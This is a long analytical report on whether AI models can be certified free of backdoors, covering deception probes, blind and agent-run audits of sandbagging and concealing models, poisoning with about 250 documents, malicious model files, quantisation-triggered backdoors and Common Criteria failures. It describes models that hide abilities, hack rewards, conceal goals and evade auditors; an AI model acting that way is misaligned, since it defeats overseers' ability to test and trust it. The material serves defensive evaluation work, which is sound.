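Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes gave false alarms on honest answers even in straightforward cases. The wording of the instructions used to build a probe accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and probes matched to one type of deception did better than a universal one. They recommend that organisations decide which threat they are worried about and choose a probe for it. A protection profile could specify the threat and the matching probe, but its author would have to know the threat in advance.

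### Blind audits by people

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Later work builds on an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective.

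Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. It works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Developers train a model to keep secrets when it writes as the assistant, and that training may not carry over when it writes as the user.

The exercise was encouraging, but it didn't include harmless models designed to look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them. Taylor and several colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team, which prepared the models, imitated this by training some of them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching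 languages.

The blue team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, and it could compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest. It judged one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

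Training was nevertheless the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. However, training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, and regard detection as unsolved.

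The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, while reading transcripts did not, but the odd habits also triggered them. The blue team had trouble deciding how far to trust the probes.

These exercises suggest that evaluators should insist on a copy of the weights. With only online access to a model, they could not run Microsoft's scanner, compute a probe or retrain the model. The grid company has the weights of its open-weight model, so it is better placed to test it than the customer of a closed model would be. But the blue team lost even though it had the weights.

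### Audits by AI agents

Human audits are slow, so researchers have started to use AI agents, which are language models that can plan and use software tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of them. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment* reports that one, which investigates a model much as the human teams did, identified the root cause of a planted problem in 10 to 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when a further agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

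AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a government might fear from an imported model. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

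The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it questioned the target at length and then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second model to write many varied document openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51.3 per cent on models trained with documents and milder training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on those trained with conversations and stronger training against confession. Somebody planting a real hidden function could choose the second combination.

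Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped the agent only on the easiest group, raising its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had the right clue but didn't use it. In one case, a tool showed that a model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. The model's hidden habit was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

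One planted behaviour resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the target write users' messages, the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The training data thus revealed the condition, as it did with Microsoft's scanner, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training.

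A better investigator might raise all of these rates, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. But all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. The task is also easier than a laboratory's, because the auditor gets ten guesses and knows that there is something to find, while a laboratory may be examining a model with no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberate fine-tuning on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges during ordinary training.

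### Looking for 250 documents

Training data has repeatedly revealed backdoors, so a certifier might ask to see it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows how few poisoned documents that data might contain. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish into the training data, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

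The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The number needed did not rise with model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also showed that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true of fine-tuning that taught models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present.

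Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. The grid company's monthly retraining might therefore weaken a backdoor of this kind, but the company couldn't rely on this. Strings that only resembled the trigger did not activate the language-switching backdoor, so some triggers must be matched more exactly than those in Microsoft's tests.

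The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, there were about 155 million of them, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. An evaluator would have to read nearly 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned, by the rule of three. At a minute each, that would take about 15 years of full-time work. Software could pick out gibberish much faster, but an attacker who wanted a subtler behaviour would write ordinary-looking text.

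Limiting untrusted sources to a small percentage of the data would not help much either. A limit of 0.1 per cent would still admit about 155,000 documents of this length to the training data of the largest model tested, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. A certifier would do better to ask who could add a few hundred documents, and whether the developer kept a fixed copy of everything it collected. An evaluator with the weights and the data could also search the data for a suspicious string found by a scanner, which is quick even in a very large collection. These checks depend on the developer handing over the data it really used. Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, so the number of documents needed to attack the largest current models is uncertain.

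### Could any of this become a prescribed test?

A protection profile needs a test that has known error rates and a stated scope, and that gives the same result in different laboratories. Microsoft's scanner comes closest to meeting these requirements. It has fixed steps, published settings and a numerical threshold, so two laboratories that scan the same file should usually agree. A profile could accurately state the scanner's scope as backdoors in which a fixed string produces a fixed output.

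The error rates are the weak point, because they tend to change when somebody else does the testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT and ICLScan detected fewer backdoors in their models than the original papers had claimed. They make a competing tool, so they had no special reason to get the best out of either, but other researchers have had similar results. BEAT, a detector that monitors changes in how a model refuses harmful requests, averaged an AUROC of 99.6 per cent in its designers' tests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it failed on a backdoor that makes a model misclassify inputs, which doesn't involve refusals. The grid company would worry about that kind of backdoor. Microsoft's figure of 36 in 41 may well be accurate for the backdoors its team planted, but the rate is likely to differ on others.

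Audits by people are harder to standardise, because a team that has learned the answer can't take the same test again. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate error rates. Anthropic reports that it and OpenAI have run their own safety evaluations on each other's public models. This brings in outside examiners but doesn't show whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict on one model.

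AI agents can repeat an audit any number of times, but their verdicts vary. In AuditBench, an agent with one of the activation-reading tools identified a planted hostility to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs on the same model. At that rate, two laboratories that each ran the agent once would disagree half the time. Pooling the results of 16 runs would almost certainly catch the behaviour, but would also produce up to 160 guesses, most of them wrong.

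A certification scheme might get more out of these benchmarks by using them to test the laboratories. It could send each laboratory a batch of models, some clean and some with planted functions, and publish how many of the altered models the laboratory caught and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. The scheme would need new, secret models for every round, since Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models along with the training data.

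## What has been found in models already in circulation

The scanners and auditors in the previous section mostly searched for things researchers had planted. The grid company plans to download a model published by strangers, so it also needs to know what people have found in such models. People have documented malicious code in model files. Claims about the weights are fewer and much harder to settle.

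### Malicious code in model files

To run its detector, the company must first load the model's files into memory. Many older models are stored in pickle, a file format of the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and some of those instructions call functions named in the file. These functions normally create tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model is used.

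*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a study by the security vendor TrendAI, describes a file of this kind that opens a connection back to the attacker. It also cites a count by another vendor, JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, or at most one model in 2,500. Both firms sell protection against such files, but other people can check such findings by reading the instructions in the file. The purpose is usually easier to judge too, since there is no legitimate reason for a table of weights to contact a stranger's server.

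Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them, and compare the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. They miss functions not on the list, and they can fail on files they can't read properly. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files broke off just after the malicious instructions. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them as unsafe. Python runs the instructions in order, so it runs the malicious ones before it reaches the damage. A stricter loader accepts only the few functions needed to rebuild a model.

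Weight-only formats avoid the problem by leaving out instructions. In safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, a file starts with a list that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file, though a malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loader.

The format protects only the file that uses it. A model may still come with separate Python code, and TrendAI points out that some platforms package models in containers, which can include a start-up script that steals passwords. Attackers can also target the software around the model. In 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component required by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The package sent them information about users' computers.

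In a 2021 demonstration called EvilModel, researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of a neural network's weights, with little effect on the network's accuracy. A file containing only weights could carry such malware, but another program would have to extract and run it.

This is a familiar kind of problem for a certification laboratory. A protection profile could require that the loader never execute code supplied in a model file. Evaluators would test the loader with files that try every known way to make it do so, and at EAL4 or above they could also check its source code for anything that would allow it. Because people wrote that code, the requirement has a definite meaning, which a requirement about learned behaviour lacks. The certificate would also remain valid when the company retrained its detector, because it would cover the loader, not the weights. It would not protect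 against a backdoor that the publisher had trained into the model.

### What the US government tested

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to work with national security agencies to assess adversaries' AI systems. The assessments were to cover security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

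CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a summer 2026 policy commentary from Just Security. None of the published accounts describes a test for backdoors, though for the first report this applies only to the summary.

| Models | Date of report | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, Chinese state narratives, adoption |
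| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship in four languages, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, safeguards |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with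 8 per cent for the American models.

These are serious weaknesses for a model that reads network logs, because an intruder can write text that ends up in a log. But anyone can exploit them without knowing a secret trigger, and weak safety training would be enough to explain them. Chinese models also differ in how vulnerable they are. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. When software kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

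The tests for state narratives come closer to looking for something planted. They compare a model's answers with the Chinese Communist Party's positions on chosen subjects. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1's answers matched misleading party positions 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured agreement with about 7 per cent of party talking points in English and 26 per cent in Chinese. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so the two pairs of figures aren't comparable, but both models matched party positions more often in Chinese. Evaluators could measure this because they already knew which subjects to ask about. If a model misbehaved only when a log mentioned one particular make of electrical transformer, they would have no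 reason to test for that.

CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which a certification scheme could also do. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro closer in capability to an American model released eight months earlier, while on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the tests in a protection profile are public.

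The Kimi K3 evaluation was narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which the model had to exploit browser flaws. It also describes a simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed in one of ten attempts. The institutes published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which its developer planned to publish the weights. Publishing this quickly is useful to buyers, but examiners can't scan the weights until they have them.

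CAISI may have looked for backdoors without publishing the results, but the grid company can't rely on results it hasn't seen. The Just Security author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the government kept the results internal for months.

The same author wants testing standards for models and lists both the presence of backdoors and susceptibility to hijacking as "measurable". I don't think the two belong together. Evaluators can measure susceptibility to hijacking by writing their own attacks and counting how many succeed, but to measure backdoors they would have to find a secret trigger that someone else chose. Existing tools can reliably find only a few simple kinds of trigger.

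According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

### Political words and insecure code

The best-known suspicious finding about a widely used model came from the security company CrowdStrike. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant details about the customer. One prompt might ask for code for a financial institution, and another for the same code for one based in Tibet.

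The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also graded 85 of the answers, and compared with those grades, the second model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

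When prompts included no added details, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because the company gives the rate for only one of these descriptions. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent answers, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 per cent of the time. Among 120 descriptions, that would happen three or four times. A consistent pattern across every prompt that mentions Tibet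 or Falun Gong would be much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike may well have found such a pattern, but readers can't check without the other rates.

Even if the effect is real, CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet this requirement taught the model to associate certain groups with bad qualities. The association may then have spread to unrelated work such as programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

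Some of the details fit that explanation better than sabotage. In CrowdStrike's Tibetan example, part of the code was not valid PHP, the programming language requested. A saboteur would want the code to work so that the customer installs it. The effect also extends beyond China's opponents. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* describes earlier CrowdStrike tests in which code for the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. A general tendency to avoid helping groups that the model associates with harm would explain both results.

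But a careful saboteur might prefer a modest rise in ordinary mistakes, because it would look like an accident. To tell sabotage from an accident, investigators would need DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to staff or testimony from somebody who worked on the model. More tests on the weights could show how large the effect is and which words cause it, but not whether anyone intended it.

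The same model has another conditional behaviour that looks more deliberate. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole task in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights, because no outside filter was running. Like a backdoor, it stays inactive until a particular name appears. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends on whether DeepSeek intended it and told anyone, and the legal duty to control content makes intent fairly plausible. R1 may therefore have both a planned and an accidental response to the same words.

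VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* was less careful. It called the political context a "smoking gun" and reported that the security flaws in one demonstration, a website for a Uyghur community, disappeared when researchers repeated the request for a neutral customer. According to CrowdStrike, the neutral version, a football fan club's website, also had flaws, but far less severe ones. The difference is still striking, since every version of the Uyghur site had severe flaws and the one CrowdStrike describes in detail left its administration page open to anyone.

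A team that tried to repeat CrowdStrike's study with several kinds of prompt and grading could not reproduce the effect (gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong). The team warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the team's own members had no background in security.

The more surprising result is their baseline, in which they graded 85 per cent of R1's ordinary answers as vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19 per cent. A reader who suspected false alarms looked through the answers and concluded that the code was that insecure. A baseline that high also leaves little room for an increase. The change CrowdStrike reported, from 19 to 27.2 per cent, multiplies the odds of a vulnerable answer by about 1.6. The same change in odds would raise 85 per cent only to 90, which a small experiment could easily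 miss. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it shows that two teams can disagree widely about what counts as vulnerable code, which a certification scheme would have to define first.

The grid company could run a similar test on its own model, adding its own name, country and suppliers to the prompts. It would need about 410 independent answers for each version of the prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise as large as the one CrowdStrike found. The test is cheap and would reveal some unwelcome behaviour, intended or not, if the company guessed which words trigger it.

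### No publicly confirmed backdoor

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Confirmation would require a trigger that others can reproduce and evidence that somebody put it there on purpose, and CrowdStrike's finding meets neither requirement.

The cases that TrendAI lists don't meet this standard either. They include malicious files, attacks through prompts, the PyTorch package and a 2023 case of tampering through online stores of model containers. TrendAI says the tampering led to the distribution of backdoored models, but it names no model or trigger. Its examples of backdoors in weights are research demonstrations, such as a 2017 network that misread stop signs with a yellow square on them.

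This record is only mildly reassuring. People found malicious pickle files once they scanned repositories for them, but the published government evaluations did not search for backdoors in weights. A well-made backdoor would also stay dormant through years of ordinary use. However, many independent researchers study the popular open-weight models, and they would probably have found a crude backdoor with a common trigger by now.

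### Signatures and bills of materials

Even if the original weights are clean, someone could alter them before they reach the company. In 2023, the French firm Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploading it under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. Digital signatures deal with this kind of attack.

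In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash of each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. A company that downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The hashes won't match if anyone has changed even one weight since the model was signed. If an impostor signed the list, the signature will carry the wrong identity, but the company has to know which identity to expect.

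The publisher signs a hash of the model files. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the signing key approved exactly those files. Checking the signature does not test how the model responds to inputs, so a model backdoored by its own publisher passes this check, just as it passes a plain checksum.

A signature also protects only the files that were signed. TrendAI reports that developers rarely sign their models and that some signatures leave out the weights or the software the model depends on. If a signature covered the weights but not the prompt template, someone could still edit the template to add an instruction to every request.

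A bill of materials is a list of what went into a product. SPDX, a standard format for such lists, has an AI section where developers can record a model's name, its training datasets and the software it needs. TrendAI proposes adding hashes of the weights, the history of any fine-tuning, and the results of tests for triggers. If somebody discovered that a public dataset had been poisoned, the company could use such a list to find out quickly whether its detector was affected.

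The supplier writes the list, however, and a signature proves who wrote it but not that it is accurate. Even an honest supplier could name a dataset correctly without knowing that it contains 250 poisoned documents. The list is more useful if it includes a hash of the training data and the supplier keeps a copy of the data, because an investigator can then confirm that the copy matches what the supplier recorded. TrendAI considers bills of materials poorly suited to detecting backdoors but recommends them, along with signatures, for tracing where a model came from.

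### When the deployed model is not the tested one

Signatures and hashes could at least tie an evaluation to a particular file, but buyers often change that file before using it, for instance by quantising the weights (rounding them to fewer digits).

CAISI tested the version of GLM-5.2 that uses 8 bits per weight, not the 16-bit version, because the developer seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. To check that compression had not made the model much worse, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics. This is a sensible check of general ability, but it can't rule out differences between the two versions on the rare inputs that would trigger a backdoor.

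Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone could exploit this gap deliberately. They built language models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once a user quantised them with common tools. In one case the quantised model wrote insecure code, and in another it inserted advertising into its answers.

Rounding makes this possible because it discards information. If a tool rounds to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed one. The researchers started from a model that misbehaved after rounding. They adjusted its full-precision weights until it behaved well, but kept every weight within the range that rounds to the same value. An evaluator who tested the published file would have found nothing wrong. The company would have created the harmful version itself by compressing a validly signed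 file with a tool that nobody had tampered with.

Fine-tuning changes a model more openly, and users can do it to remove behaviour as well as to add it. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, so CAISI's results for GLM-5.2's safeguards apply only to the model as published. Behaviour can also spread to new models through training. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, and the smaller model often showed the political effect more strongly than R1 did. A buyer who chose it because it was based on an American model would still have got that effect.

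The company should therefore have its detector tested after the last conversion or round of training, on the hardware that will run it, and record a hash of the tested file.

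## How certified products have failed in the field

If a laboratory certified the grid company's accelerator, the company would want to know how often laboratories miss something serious. Nobody has a record of this for AI models. But governments have issued Common Criteria certificates for other products since about 2000, and researchers have found serious flaws in some of those products years after certification.

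### Matching certificates with published flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) compared 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of reported flaws. Their software searched for entries with the same vendor as the certificate, a similar product name and a compatible version number. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and judged 89 per cent of the matches correct.

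The software found at least one vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, or about 7 per cent of the total. However, it could link flaws only to the 684 certified products for which it found a catalogue entry, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. The share among all certified products is probably lower, because a product is more likely to have an entry once somebody has reported a flaw in it.

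About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41 per cent were already public. Vendors may have fixed many of these in the certified version, but readers often can't tell from the public documents. One vendor waited until three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the certificate was issued.

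Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher level always goes with fewer or milder flaws and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The table gives the results for the EAL and some individual requirements.

| What the evaluation graded | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
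|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Interface specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The EAL did not predict the number of flaws. The correlation was −0.02, which chance could easily produce. Most products had no matched flaw, so even a real effect would look weak in this data. Flaws in products with higher EALs tended to be less severe, but the EAL accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity ranking (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The study can't show which requirement helped, because a higher EAL raises several requirements at once.

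The researchers left smartcards out of this analysis because they had found only two distinct flaws in them. They explain that the smartcard industry doesn't use the database as its main place to report vulnerabilities. Smartcard chips receive some of the strictest evaluations, so the correlations reveal little about the most closely examined products. The best evidence on those products comes from individual cases.

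### ROCA and the pattern in the keys

An RSA key pair, used for encryption and digital signatures, is built from two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can work out the primes from it can forge the owner's signature. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) reported in *ROCA* that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon chose primes in a way that made it practical to work them out from the public key.

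The pattern in the library's primes is easiest to see when they are divided by 11. Ordinary large primes leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often. Infineon's primes left only 1 or 10, and so did their products, which are part of the public keys. An ordinary public key has a one in five chance of leaving 1 or 10, so the chance that ten ordinary keys would all do so is about one in 10 million. Other small divisors gave similar patterns.

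An attacker needed only the public key and some rented computing time. Nemec and colleagues put the cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit one. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

The ROCA flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. According to *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), an article from the security company RSA, the smartcard chip and its firmware were certified at EAL5+, and the version for computers, the trusted platform module (TPM), at EAL4+. The plus sign means the vendor added requirements from above the stated level.

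The researchers, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, Ca' Foscari University in Venice and the British firm Enigma Bridge, found the flaw in January 2017. They told Infineon at the start of February and the public on 16 October. Evaluators at these levels can read the source code, but the researchers found the flaw without seeing it. They noticed a statistical pattern in a large number of keys they had collected from smartcards for an earlier study. An evaluation laboratory could have run the same analysis.

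The flaw spread widely because makers of cards and passports build on certified chips and libraries. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those. The connections were hard to follow at the time. An Austrian organisation's incident memo, sent to all EU member states in June 2017, named a company that built products on the chip instead of the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their identity cards. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November, and that officials had seen no evidence of identity theft.

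### EUCLEAK and 80 evaluations

Infineon's library contained another flaw, which went unnoticed for longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, describes how he found it at NinjaLab, a small French security company. It affects a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the owner's long-term private key and *h* is a short number computed from the message. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and *N* is public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore solve the equation for *d*.

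The time the chip took to compute *k*⁻¹ depended on the secret number *k*, and a probe held near the chip could measure that time from its electromagnetic signals. Infineon had tried to prevent such leaks by first multiplying *k* by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try every possibility. Roche needed a few minutes with an opened device, equipment costing about €10,000 and roughly a day of computing. His main target was the YubiKey 5, a widely used login key.

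Roche estimates that the vulnerable chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. The TPMs were evaluated at the second-highest grade of vulnerability analysis and the other chips at the highest. He reported the flaw to Infineon in April 2024 and published it on 3 September, after Infineon had a working fix. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the result.

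The evaluators were probably not careless. Infineon computed *k*⁻¹ with a form of the extended Euclidean algorithm, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on that algorithm. Another research team had described it as safe in a similar setting. Evaluators could see both the algorithm and the short random number in the source code, but no published attack gave them a reason to worry. Roche himself needed two years, with long breaks, to develop the attack, and at one point he gave up.

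The 80 evaluations were not independent attempts to find the flaw, because they covered much of the same code, and Janovsky and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. If they had been independent, the rule of three would put each one's chance of finding the flaw below about 4 per cent. Even then, the figure would apply only to this flaw, which became famous because everybody had missed it. Flaws that the laboratories caught would appear only in their confidential reports.

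Two findings from 2019 also involved chips that leaked ECDSA secrets through timing. TPM-Fail affected a TPM from STMicroelectronics and Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, both of which had Common Criteria certificates. In the Minerva case, the card's cryptographic library had secure functions and fast ones without the same protection, and the card's developer had probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library's public security target, which is a certification document, described both sets.

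### Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspect standard

Nobody has produced evidence that these flaws were deliberate. By contrast, many cryptographers believe that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The international standards body ISO adopted the method in 2005, and NIST published it as a standard in June 2006.

Dual_EC_DRBG generates the unpredictable numbers that computers need to create encryption keys. It starts from a secret number *s* and two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result's first coordinate. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the first coordinate of that result as the next secret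 number.

The danger is that whoever chose the points may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. In that case,

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The holder of *d* can recover *sQ* from one output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives the generator's next secret number, and from then on the holder can predict every output. Cryptographers call this a backdoor even though it needs no trigger. The generator works the same way for everybody, and *d* lets its holder read what others can't.

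*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the warnings about the generator. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the standards project where *Q* had come from. The colleague replied that it was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating *Q* and had told him not to discuss that alternative publicly. In early 2006, other researchers showed that the generator's output was measurably biased, but NIST kept the design.

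In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly explained how somebody who had generated the points could predict the output. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard. Nobody had such evidence, but *P* and *Q* would look the same whether or not somebody had kept *d*.

In September 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to the *New York Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default generator in one of RSA's products. NIST withdrew the generator from its draft guidance on 21 April 2014, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia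 article. Project Bullrun, a research site on the affair, leaves open whether the designers created the backdoor on purpose.

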